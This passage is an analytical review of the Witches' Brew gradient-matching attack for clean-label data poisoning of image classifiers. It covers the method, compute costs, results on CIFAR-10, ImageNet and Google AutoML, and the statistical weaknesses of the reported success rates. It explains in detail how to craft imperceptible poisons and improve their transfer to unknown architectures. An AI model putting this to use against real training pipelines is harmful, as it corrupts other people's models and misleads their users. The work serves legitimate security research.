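MetaPoison needs a lot of computation because each update to the poisons requires running training steps on 24 surrogate models, using the whole training set. *Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, dropped this look-ahead. Its method, gradient matching, needs only one surrogate with fixed weights and computes gradients only for the poisons and the target image. It succeeded more often than MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 and reduced the computation needed to attack ImageNet to a few hours on one graphics card.

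### Imitating a mislabelled photograph

The clean-label constraint prevents the attacker from adding the otter photograph to the training set under the label "Labrador retriever". Without this constraint, the victim's training on that mislabelled photograph would minimise the adversarial loss, because deep networks can fit almost any labels.

A training image changes the weights through the gradient it contributes to a training step. If altered pictures of Labradors contributed the same gradient as the mislabelled otter, training on them would have the same effect. The attacker therefore looks for perturbations Δᵢ that satisfy

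$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

where P is the number of poisons. The left-hand side is the adversarial gradient, which the otter would contribute under the wrong label. The right-hand side is the average gradient of the poisons under their correct labels. Ideally, the two would match at all the weights θ that the victim model passes through during training.

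An exact match throughout training is out of reach, because gradients vary enormously in size from one stage to another. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}),\ \sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}})\big\|\cdot\big\|\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big\|}$$

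Here θ stands for the weights of the surrogate, a network already trained on clean data. The optimization changes only the poisons' pixels. The objective covers the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision works on the output of the last feature layer, and the poisons do not have to resemble the target in feature space.

A network with just two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the adversarial gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the poisons' gradient is (2, −1), which has length √5. After the attacker adjusts some pixels, the poisons' gradient becomes (2, 1). The cosine similarity rises from 0.18 to 0.89:

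$$\frac{3\cdot 2+4\cdot(-1)}{5\sqrt5}\approx 0.18\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\frac{3\cdot 2+4\cdot 1}{5\sqrt5}\approx 0.89$$

In training, the victim subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a step size of 0.01, a step along the first poison gradient lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.02, and a step along the second lowers it by about 0.10, even though the second gradient is no larger. The victim sees nothing odd, because either step also makes the network better at recognising the Labradors as Labradors.

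Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the gradients. If the adversarial gradient is (3, 4), a poison gradient of (0.3, 0.4) scores a perfect 1, although it is only a tenth as long. By ordinary distance it is a worse match than (2, 1), because it is 4.5 from the adversarial gradient and (2, 1) is 3.2 away. When Geiping and colleagues minimised squared distance instead of the cosine objective, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Squared distance worked better only on versions of ResNet-18 with a base width below 16 channels, instead of the usual 64.

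### Restarts and augmentation

The attacker improves the poisons in small steps. Each step calculates how changing each pixel would affect the cosine similarity, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and trims any change that exceeds ε. Geiping and colleagues used 250 steps; with 50, the success rate fell to 40%. Because the search starts from random perturbations and can end at a mediocre solution, they ran it eight times and kept the set of poisons with the lowest value of 𝓑. These restarts take little compute because the attacker can compare the candidates without training a victim model on any of them.

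More restarts and averaging over several surrogates each raised the success rate on CIFAR-10, but neither was essential. In a plot of these tests in Fowl's thesis, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), every combination succeeded in roughly 85% of runs or more, including a single search on a single surrogate. The thesis describes the same work as *Witches' Brew*, on which Fowl was one of two lead authors.

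Augmentation by the victim is a more serious obstacle. Victims usually shift, crop and flip their training images at random, so the network rarely trains on a poison exactly as the attacker computed it. The attack on ResNet-18 succeeded in every run when neither side used augmentation, but its success rate dropped to 32.5% when only the victim did.

Geiping and colleagues countered this by augmenting the poisons while computing them. At each step, they applied a random shift, crop and possibly a flip to every poison and calculated the effect of each original pixel through that transformation. The perturbation therefore had to work across many versions of the image. With this change, the success rate against a victim who augments rose to 91.25%.

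They conclude that augmentation can replace a large ensemble of surrogates, since eight surrogates without it had a 78.75% success rate. But with ten targets per experiment, the standard errors are about 12 points for the ensemble and 6 for augmentation, so the two methods could easily be equally effective. The recovery from 32.5% to 91.25% is much too large to be due to chance.

### Why aligned gradients lower the adversarial loss

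A short argument, adapted from a classical theorem in optimisation, shows how the victim can lower the adversarial loss without knowing that it exists. Let gₖ be the gradient of the victim's training loss at step k, aₖ the adversarial gradient at the same weights, and γₖ the angle between them. The victim updates the weights by θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖgₖ, where αₖ is the step size. Assume also that the adversarial loss is smooth, in the sense that moving the weights by a distance d changes its gradient by at most L·d. Then

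$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\|a_k\|\,\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2L\,\|g_k\|^2$$

The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction. The last term allows for curvature, which can spoil the gain if the step is too long. (The usual version of this bound has L/2 instead of L, so the result is on the safe side.) The adversarial loss falls whenever the gain is larger than the allowance for curvature, and dividing both by αₖ‖gₖ‖² gives the condition

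$$\alpha_kL\;<\;\frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}\cos\gamma_k$$

The thesis and the main text of *Witches' Brew* both print the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but the proof in both leads to the form given here. Any positive cosine works if the steps are short enough, and a better match allows longer steps. If the victim trained only on the poisons in the two-weight example, αL would have to stay below 0.4 with the gradient (2, −1) and below 2 with (2, 1).

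Geiping and colleagues also claim that if the cosine stays above some fixed positive value from a certain point in training, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero, so the network settles at a stationary point of the adversarial loss. This does not quite follow, because their proof treats every step as if it were as long as the condition permits, and real steps can be much shorter.

Gradient alignment guarantees that training lowers the adversarial loss, but not necessarily by enough to change the label. For example, a network could have a single weight θ, a training loss of θ²/2 and an adversarial loss of (θ + 5)²/2. If training starts at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5, the two gradients point the same way at every step, and every step satisfies the condition. But training ends at θ = 0, where the training loss has its minimum. The adversarial loss falls from 18 to 12.5, and it would reach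 zero only at θ = −5.

The argument also assumes that the gradients stay aligned while the victim trains. The attacker optimises the poisons only for the surrogate's weights, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets. Geiping and colleagues point out that with no limit on the perturbations, the best poison would be a copy of the target image, whose gradient would match at any weights. With ε = 8 or 16, a match at one set of weights may not hold at another. How much the surrogate matters seems to depend on the perturbation bound. With ε = 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be good enough, while with ε = 8 the attack kept improving as the surrogate trained for longer.

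Another gap is that the condition applies to the gradient of the whole training loss, most of which comes from clean images, while the attacker controls only the poisons' share. Suppose 1% of the images are poisons and the average clean gradient in the two-weight example is (−0.01, −0.01), which is very short but points almost directly opposite the adversarial gradient. With the original poison gradient of (2, −1), the combined gradient has a cosine similarity of −0.44 with the adversarial one. With the better poisons' gradient of (2, 1), the similarity is 0.61, so the whole training step now helps the attacker. If the clean gradient were ten times longer, the similarity would be negative even with the better poisons. Clean and poison gradients both shrink as the network learns to fit the images, so only measurement can show whether the combined gradient is aligned with the adversarial one.

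Finally, the proof covers only full gradient descent, which uses every training image at every step. Real victims train on small random batches, with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous ones) and weight decay.

Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment during training. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data, compared the gradient of each batch with the adversarial gradient, and averaged the similarity over each epoch. Early in training, the similarity was positive for both networks. It stayed positive on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data, as expected, because a network that gets better at classifying otters also assigns a lower probability to the target being a Labrador.

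The similarities are much smaller than those in the worked example. In Fowl's plots, they peak at roughly 0.1 and stay at or below about 0.01 after the fourteenth epoch, when the victim first cuts the learning rate. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. Many batches contain one poison or none, which dilutes the average. Geiping and colleagues argue that the sign of the similarity matters more than its size, which is reasonable for a push repeated over thousands of steps. The measurement supports their explanation of how the attack works, but it covers individual training runs and does not show that alignment will persist for other targets or training recipes.

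### Where the saving comes from

MetaPoison has to process clean images along with the poisons, because it simulates the victim's training steps. The objective 𝓑 involves only the poisons and the target. Its cost is therefore proportional to the number of poisons P, not to the size of the training set:

$$\text{cost}\approx R\cdot M\cdot P\cdot c'$$

R is the number of restarts, M the number of steps in each, and c′ the compute for one poison in one step. With eight restarts of 250 steps, the attacker updates each poison 2,000 times. At a budget of 0.1% on ImageNet, the attacker processes about 2.6 million images, as many as in two epochs of ordinary training. Each pass takes more compute than usual because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. Doubling the figure to allow for this, as Geiping and colleagues do for MetaPoison, gives about four epochs.

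| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | 24, trained further after every update | 1, fixed |
| Images processed per update | Whole training set | Poisons and target |
| Updates to the poisons | 60 | 250, run 8 times |
| Equivalent epochs, ImageNet at a 0.1% budget | 8,893 | About 4 |
| GPU time for ImageNet | Over 500 days (projected) | Under 4 hours |

The projected 500 GPU-days equal 12,000 GPU-hours, about 3,000 times the four-hour maximum for gradient matching. Comparing epochs instead gives a ratio of about 2,200, which is close for such rough arithmetic.

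The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1%, the same 2,000 updates per poison amount to about 40 epochs, so MetaPoison needs only about 220 times as much compute as gradient matching. Gradient matching saves the most compute on large datasets, where attackers can alter only a tiny share of the images, because its compute falls with the budget and MetaPoison's doesn't.

The four hours do not include training the surrogate, which Geiping and colleagues downloaded from torchvision, a public library that offers networks already trained on ImageNet. At the 81 minutes per epoch implied by their projection for MetaPoison, training a ResNet-18 surrogate for 40 epochs would have taken about 54 GPU-hours. An attacker who had to train the surrogate would therefore need up to 58 GPU-hours in total, most of them for the surrogate, which is still about 200 times less than MetaPoison. Bisberg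 and Rose, in *An Analysis of: Witches' Brew*, count the need for a trained model among the conditions that limit the attack. This condition is easy to meet for ImageNet but harder for a private dataset that no public model was trained on.

Gradient matching also requires less knowledge of the data than simulating training steps, which requires the clean images that will share batches with the poisons. For gradient matching, the attacker needs only the images they intend to alter, the target photograph and a trained network.

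Gradient matching also has uses outside security, because many other tasks have the same nested form as poisoning. Bisberg and Rose give the example of dataset condensation, in which researchers build a small training set that can replace a large one. The researchers can adjust the small set until its gradients point the same way as those of the full data, instead of training a network on each candidate set and measuring its test error.

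### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on the same ten targets used for feature collision, again with eight victim models per target. They had tuned their settings on a different set of random cases. The victim models trained for 40 epochs with random crops and flips, momentum and weight decay.

At a budget of 1% with ε = 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. The standard errors were about 4 and 8 points, so there is little doubt that gradient matching is better in this setting. The gap was wider on a six-layer network, at 86.25% against 35%, but there gradient matching used a bound of ε = 32 and MetaPoison used ε = 16, because MetaPoison did worse with the looser bound. Overall accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 92%, with a drop on the order of 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues later ran 900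 attacks on photographs of airplanes. Their mean success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between targets.

The from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues is harder because it uses a tighter bound of ε = 8 and trains for 200 epochs. Poisons computed on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of cases when the victim also used a ResNet-18, 36% when it used MobileNet-V2, a compact network of similar design, and 8% when it used VGG11, an older type of network. The average is just under 30%, slightly above the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues recorded for the same attack. The success rate on ResNet-18 is half what it was in the other set of tests, but it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the smaller perturbations and how much to the longer training.

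Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised the success rate on ResNet-18 to 55% but left it at 7% on VGG11. With six surrogates, two of each of the three architectures, the same poisons succeeded in 49%, 38% and 35% of cases respectively. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can therefore compensate by including the likely ones among the surrogates, though this takes several times the computation. We can't tell from these tests how well the poisons would work on an architecture the attacker left out.

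Researchers still use this benchmark and attack. The October 2026 paper *SAGE*, which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, adopts the benchmark's settings and uses gradient matching as its example of an attack that works on models trained from scratch.

Geiping and colleagues also tried to make a network mislabel several targets at once. The last column of the table shows the average number of targets mislabeled as intended, which is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets.

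| Total budget | Targets | Budget per target | Success per target | Targets mislabelled on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.5% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.25% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4% | 4 | 1% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 5 | 1% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 6% | 6 | 1% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 4% | 16 | 0.25% | 18% | 2.9 |

When the total budget stays at 1%, the success rate per target falls as more targets share that budget. Fowl reports a test in which five targets shared the 1% and the attack succeeded on 32% of them. This is higher than the 18% that comes from dividing the single-target rate of 90% by five, and Fowl takes the difference as a sign that the targets do not cancel out one another's gradient alignment.

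In the rows with a constant 1% budget per target, success fell from about 90% to 65% with four targets and 31% with six, which suggests that the targets weren't competing only for poisons. The larger total budget doesn't explain the drop, because an attack on a single target with a 6% budget still succeeded 90% of the time.

This may be partly because the victim's training steps add up the gradients of all the poisons, and the sum cannot point in several directions at once. If n target gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the direction that best matches all of them has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each, which is 0.71 for two targets and 0.5 for four. Geiping and colleagues drew their targets at random, so the images had little in common beyond their class. The gradients might be easier to match together if the targets were several photographs of the same object.

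## The first attack on full ImageNet training

Computing the poisons takes under four GPU-hours, so a university group can afford to attack full ImageNet training. Geiping and colleagues carried out the attack in 2020 and presented it in 2021 as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They altered at most 0.1% of the training images, trained new networks on the whole set, and checked how each network labelled one photograph.

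### Ten photographs drawn at random

Targeted poisoning works much better on some photographs than on others, and its success also depends on the choice of classes. Shafahi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had both concentrated on two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, dogs with birds and frogs with airplanes. Geiping and colleagues warn that hand-picked pairs can misrepresent how well an attack works on average. For ImageNet, they drew ten target images at random from the 50,000 validation images and assigned each a random adversarial class.

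| Target image | Adversarial class |
|---|---|
| Otter | Labrador retriever |
| Warthog | Bib |
| Orange | Radiator |
| Theatre curtain | Maillot (a swimsuit) |
| Hartebeest (an antelope) | Capuchin (a monkey) |
| Burrito | Plunger |
| Jackfruit | Spider web |
| King snake | Hyena |
| Flat-coated retriever | Alp |
| Window screen | Hard disc |

Researchers who draw their targets at random can still cherry-pick by repeating the draw until the targets look easy. Geiping and colleagues published their seeds, the numbers that start the random generator, and these follow a simple pattern (1000000000, 1100000000, 1110000000 and so on up to 1111111111). A search for a favourable draw would be unlikely to produce that series.

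The otter-Labrador pair is first in the list and became the paper's main illustration, but its classes are more alike than those in most of the other pairs. Both are furry animals, and a network might occasionally confuse them without any poisoning. Only two other pairs match two animals. In the remaining seven, the attacker wants errors that an ordinary network would almost never make, such as calling a burrito a plunger or a dog an alp.

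### Training the victims

For each pair, Geiping and colleagues altered photographs from the adversarial class, so the otter attack used photographs of Labradors and the burrito attack used photographs of plungers. The surrogate was a public torchvision network trained on clean ImageNet, with the same architecture as the victim model. They kept the settings from CIFAR-10, with one surrogate and eight restarts of 250 steps.

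The victim models started from random weights and trained for 40 epochs with momentum and weight decay. For ResNet-18, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 14, 24 and 35. The victim scaled every picture to 256 × 256 pixels, kept the central 224 × 224, added a blank border of 28 pixels, and then took a random 224 × 224 crop. The victim also flipped the picture from left to right half the time. This cropping can shift a picture by up to an eighth of its width but doesn't rescale it, whereas many ImageNet recipes also enlarge a random part of each picture.

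Geiping and colleagues trained eight victim models on each poisoned dataset for CIFAR-10 but only one for ImageNet, evidently because ImageNet training takes so much compute. One ResNet-18 takes about 54 GPU-hours to train, more than 13 times as long as the poisons take to compute. Ten targets in each of six settings therefore required some 3,200 GPU-hours of victim training, or 135 GPU-days. Eight victim models per target would have taken about three GPU-years. A real attacker doesn't need this compute, because the victim does the training.

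### Eight successes in ten

With a poison budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, the attack against ResNet-18 succeeded for eight of the ten targets (80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%). Coincidence cannot explain eight successes, because each network could have assigned any of 999 wrong labels. The attack also did not depend on the target resembling the adversarial class. Only three of the ten pairs matched two animals, so at least five of the eight successes came from the other seven pairs.

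The two failures are harder to interpret. Each target was tested on one victim model, so a failure could mean either that the photograph is hard to attack or that the training run was unlucky. Geiping and colleagues also mention that a network usually stops giving the target its correct label before it assigns the adversarial one, so an attack that failed by their definition may still have made the network misclassify the photograph.

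The attacker changed the target's label with 640 poisons, without replacing an entire class. Only about 25,000 of the run's 400,000 training steps included any of them.

The alterations were also faint. Geiping and colleagues describe the poisoned images as barely distinguishable from the originals even side by side, and someone checking a real dataset would have no originals to compare. The researchers did not try to hide the changes further, for instance by optimising them to be less visible to the human eye.

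These success rates are higher than those on CIFAR-10 under the same perturbation bound. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, gradient matching with ε = 8 succeeded in 45% of cases on ResNet-18, although the poisons made up 1% of the data, 20 times the share used on ImageNet. The benchmark's victim models trained for 200 epochs instead of 40, which may explain part of the difference.

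The datasets probably matter too. The ImageNet attack used 640 poisons, about half of a class, while the benchmark used 500, a tenth of a class. ImageNet images are also much larger. With three colour values per pixel, 640 of them give the attacker about 96 million values to adjust, compared with 1.5 million for 500 CIFAR-10 images. Having more values should make it easier to steer the gradient while keeping each change small, though Geiping and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

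Geiping and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with budgets of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, testing each with bounds of ε = 16 and ε = 8. They then attacked VGG16, MobileNet-V2 and the deeper ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.1% and ε = 16. They published the success rates as bar charts and gave only one, 80%, as a number. They report that the results extend to other popular models, and Fowl names MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50 among them.

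In the comparison of architectures, the attacker had twice the perturbation and budget used for the 80% result, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the other networks are equally easy to poison under the tighter limits. The paper's introduction mentions a successful attack on ResNet-34 with a budget of 0.1% and perturbations of less than 8, but gives no success rate.

A precise rate for the 0.01% budget would be especially useful. That budget is 128 images, about a tenth of a class, the same share as in the usual CIFAR-10 experiment. It is also the only one of the three budgets that leaves most of the class unmodified.

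### Victims with another architecture

In all these runs, the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Geiping and colleagues also computed poisons on one architecture and trained victims with another, using a budget of 0.1%, ε = 16 and ten runs for each combination. They found that the poisons can still produce the intended label, but again give the rates only in a chart.

Transfer probably depends on the pair of architectures, as it did on CIFAR-10. Adding the victim's likely architectures to the surrogates improved transfer there, but Geiping and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet because they thought ensembles required too much compute.

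Their objection applies mainly to an attacker who has to train the surrogates. For ImageNet, torchvision offers trained networks of many architectures, so an attacker could download all the likely ones and would need only the extra time to craft the poisons. Crafting them with six surrogates the size of ResNet-18 would take about a day on one graphics card. An attacker could therefore achieve better transfer than was measured with a single surrogate.

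### When the victim uses only part of the data

An attacker who posts altered photographs online cannot count on the victim collecting all of them. Geiping and colleagues give the example of 1,000 poisoned images on social media, of which the victim finds 300. To test how much such losses matter, they deleted a random part of the ImageNet training set, including some of the poisoned images, before training the victim's model.

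The attack succeeded in all five runs (100%) with 50% of the data removed, and in three of five (60%) with 70% removed. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the 100% rate does not mean that deleting half the data helps the attacker. The test does show that the attack can work when some of the poisons are missing. Gradient matching computes the poisons together so that their combined gradient points in the direction the attacker needs, and it was not obvious that a random subset would still work.

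The test is easier for the attacker than the social-media example, because the deletion removes clean images at the same rate as poisons. If 0.1% of the images are poisoned at the start, 0.1% of the remaining images are still poisoned. If the victim instead missed 70% of the poisons but collected every clean image, only 0.03% of the training set would be poisoned. Training on less data also tends to produce a less accurate network, which may be easier to poison.

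In a second version of the test, the surrogate also trained on a random part of the data, and the victim trained on a newly drawn part. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs when each model trained on half the data and in 60% when each trained on 30%. With 30%, only about 30% of the victim's images had also been in the surrogate's training set. The main experiment had left open whether the attack depended on overlap, because the public surrogate had trained on clean versions of practically everything the victim would use. The attack does not seem to need that much overlap, although this evidence also comes from only five runs per setting.

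### Two attacks on Google's AutoML

The hardest test for the attacker was Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers for its customers. Customers uploaded labelled pictures and chose how long training should take and how fast the finished model should run. Google did not reveal the architecture or the training recipe, so this was a black-box setting.

Huang and colleagues had attacked the service first, with MetaPoison. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images crafted on ResNet20, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With a poison budget of 0.5%, the service's models labelled the target bird a dog more than 15% of the time. Accuracy on other images hardly changed.

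Geiping and colleagues tried the same idea with ImageNet and the otter. Google's AutoML accepted at most a million images, so they uploaded no more than 950 per class, slightly under 950,000 in total, to leave room for the 50,000 validation images. Their surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet. They ran AutoML's training on the poisoned set five times. "Labrador retriever" was the top label for the otter in one run and among the top five in all five runs.

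| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | ImageNet, just under 950,000 images |
| Poison budget | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Poisons as a share of their class | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| Perturbation bound | ε = 8, plus a slight colour shift | ε = 32 |
| Target images | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Training time per model | 1 node-hour | 10 node-hours |
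| Success rate | Over 15% | 20% |

The two success rates are similar, but the 20% represents a single model, so we can't tell from them which method is better. The ImageNet attack also needed far more favourable conditions. The bound of ε = 32 allows changes four times as large as those used for the 80% result. Since 0.1% of the uploaded set is about 950 images, nearly every Labrador photograph Google's system received was poisoned.

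By the usual definition, four of the five attacks failed. Geiping and colleagues call the attack measurably effective because the adversarial class always reached the top five. That is probably right, since many animals look more like an otter than a Labrador does, including several of the otter's close relatives in ImageNet. But they report no AutoML model trained on clean data, so it isn't clear how far the poisons raised the adversarial class in the ranking. A clean comparison would have been particularly helpful for this pair, which seems the most likely to be confused without poisoning.

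Outsiders also could not tell whether AutoML trained the models from scratch or started from a network Google had already trained. The models reached 69% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, so they were at least competent classifiers. The experiment shows that poisons can have some effect on a system the attacker knows almost nothing about, but it tested only one photograph.

### The claim to be first

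According to Geiping and colleagues, no earlier poisoning method had caused targeted misclassification in modern networks that the victim trains from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. These qualifiers matter because researchers had already altered ImageNet pictures for other purposes and poisoned networks that used ImageNet in other ways.

The attack is targeted, unlike the method in *Radioactive Data* (2020), in which Sablayrolles and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs so that they could later detect whether a network had trained on them. Their changes leave a statistical trace in the network but are not supposed to change how it labels any image. Huang and colleagues point out that targeted poisons could serve the same purpose. A copyright holder could alter pictures so that any network trained on them mislabels a target image known only to the holder, then test a suspect network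 on that image.

"From scratch" excludes the dog-and-fish experiments of Shafahi and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer. "Full-sized" excludes TinyImageNet, where both gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope have succeeded from scratch. It also excludes experiments on a handful of ImageNet classes, which take much less compute and let the attacker control a far larger share of the data.

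The sentence that states the claim omits "clean-label", although the term appears earlier in the paper's abstract. That term matters more to the achievement than any other, because an attacker who could choose the labels could simply add mislabelled copies of the otter photograph.

The claim appears to hold when all four conditions are included, since no earlier attack meets them all. Fowl's thesis makes the broader and less convincing claim that this was the first demonstration that modern networks trained at an industrial scale are vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and that previous attacks worked only in toy settings on simple datasets. CIFAR-10 is a simple dataset, but MetaPoison, which Fowl co-authored, had already fooled models trained by a commercial service.

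Later researchers have not always treated ImageNet as the main advance. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) traces the same line of work from fine-tuning attacks through MetaPoison to gradient matching. It credits gradient matching with higher success rates and faster computation when models are trained from scratch, but does not mention the size of the dataset. However, the faster computation made the ImageNet experiment possible.

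All five authors of *MetaPoison* also worked on *Witches' Brew*, so the judgement that MetaPoison needed too much computation for ImageNet came from the people who had built it. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it needed. But the overlap also means that one circle of researchers produced both the main evidence for from-scratch poisoning on CIFAR-10 and the first evidence on ImageNet, which makes independent confirmation more valuable.

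### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the original experiment on full ImageNet. Others have since used gradient matching on ImageNet, but with different aims or training recipes, so their success rates do not directly confirm the original 80%.

Another group could partly repeat the experiment fairly easily, because Geiping and colleagues released their code and sets of poisoned images, with an ID for each clean picture that a poison replaces. The group could put these images into its own copy of ImageNet and train a ResNet-18, without computing any poisons. Training would take about 54 GPU-hours per run on the cards used in 2020. Several runs with the same poisons would show whether an attack that succeeded once succeeds reliably, which the original experiment could not establish.

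A full repeat would also recompute the poisons for new targets. Geiping and colleagues recommend that later researchers draw new pairs, and more of them where computing power allows, so that attacks do not become tuned to one set of photographs.

Armory's *Witches' Brew Poisoning* documents a version of the attack built outside the original project, in a test bed for machine-learning security. Users can choose the target images or have the software pick them at random. The poisons take much longer to compute than those for the software's backdoor attacks, so it can save a poisoned dataset and reuse it in later runs.

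Armory measures the attack success rate separately from the share of targets that keep their correct label. This would distinguish an otter that the network still labels correctly from one that it mislabels as a beaver. The ImageNet experiment counts both as failures. Armory's documentation describes how to set up these measurements but reports no results.

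## Success rates: few runs, easy targets and hard targets

The 80% success rate on ImageNet comes from only ten trained networks, one for each target image. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed on at least eight of ten targets about 5% of the time.

The usual error bar, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, assumes a normal distribution and is unreliable with so few results. For eight successes in ten, it runs from 55% to 105%. For five in five, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same faults in tests of language models. In their simulations, error bars meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 test questions.

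The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation. For eight successes in ten, it extends from 44% to 97%. If the true rate were 44%, there would be a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes, and if it were 97%, there would be a 2.5% chance of eight or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval somewhat too wide in practice and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays between 0% and 100%. The table applies all three methods to the ImageNet results.

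| ImageNet experiment | Successes | Usual error bar | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.05% budget, ε = 8 | 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 44% to 97% | 49% to 94% |
| Google's AutoML, otter only | 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 0.5% to 72% | 4% to 62% |
| Half of the data removed | 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 70% of the data removed | 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 15% to 95% | 23% to 88% |

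Small samples also make it hard to compare settings. Geiping and colleagues reused the same ten targets for different budgets and perturbation bounds, so the settings can be compared target by target. But if the attack succeeded on eight targets in one setting, it would have to fail on at least six of those eight in another for a standard test to find the difference significant at the 5% level. Ten targets are therefore enough to detect only large differences between settings.

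### Two sources of variation

Results vary between training runs as well as between photographs. Geiping and colleagues warn that the same poisoned dataset may work against one victim model and fail against another.

Training results vary from run to run even without poisons. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained a 50-layer ResNet on clean ImageNet with the same recipe. The networks all reached about 76% accuracy, but two networks disagreed on an average of 15% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement was about 6%. Some disagreement remained even when the researchers fixed the initial weights, the image order and the augmentation, because graphics cards do not calculate in exactly the same way each time. A poisoned target may be more sensitive to such differences than an average image if the attack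 has pushed it close to the boundary between two classes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variation for language models, where test questions take the place of targets and repeated answers take the place of training runs. Let p be the success rate for one particular target over many training runs, and let μ be the average of p over all possible targets. If researchers attack n random targets and train K victim models for each, their estimate of μ has the variance

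$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

Var(p) measures how much the targets differ, and the other term measures the randomness of training. With one victim model per target, as on ImageNet, K is 1 and the sum in brackets always equals μ(1 − μ), whatever the share from each source. Results from one run per target therefore cannot distinguish an attack that has an 80% chance of getting any photograph mislabelled as intended from one that always works on 80% of photographs and never on the rest. Eight successes in ten are equally likely in both cases.

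The difference would matter to a victim who retrains regularly. In the first case, most new versions of the model would label the otter a Labrador and the others would label it correctly. In the second, either every version would mislabel it or none would.

Repeated runs on the same targets would separate the two cases, but they are an inefficient way to make the average more precise. In Miller's worked example, the success rates of individual targets are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Ten targets with one run each give a standard error of 16 percentage points. Eight runs per target reduce it to 10 points, and even unlimited runs leave it at 9. Using the same 80 runs on 80 different targets reduces it to under 6 points. On ImageNet, a new target would take hardly more compute than a repeat, because nearly all the compute goes into training the victim model.

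Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for using a single initialisation or a single target image. Their benchmark draws 100 random cases, which gives a better estimate of the average success rate but doesn't show whether a failure was due to the target or to the training run.

### Always or hardly ever

Xu and colleagues ran enough attacks on CIFAR-10 to measure how much targets differ in difficulty. They first presented the work at a 2025 workshop under the title *Not All Samples Are Equal* and revised the paper in September 2026. In one experiment, they ran 900 gradient-matching attacks with a poison budget of 1% and tested each set of poisons on eight victim models. The average success rate was 78.94%, close to the 80% on ImageNet, but few attacks had a rate near that average.

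The attack succeeded against all eight victim models in 58.67% of cases, and against three or fewer (less than 40%) in 17.44%. If every attack had had the same 78.94% chance of success in each run, only about 15% of cases would have produced eight successes, and about 1% would have produced three or fewer. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the attacks themselves. An attack that succeeded in all eight runs may still fail sometimes, since one with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all eight 43% of the time.

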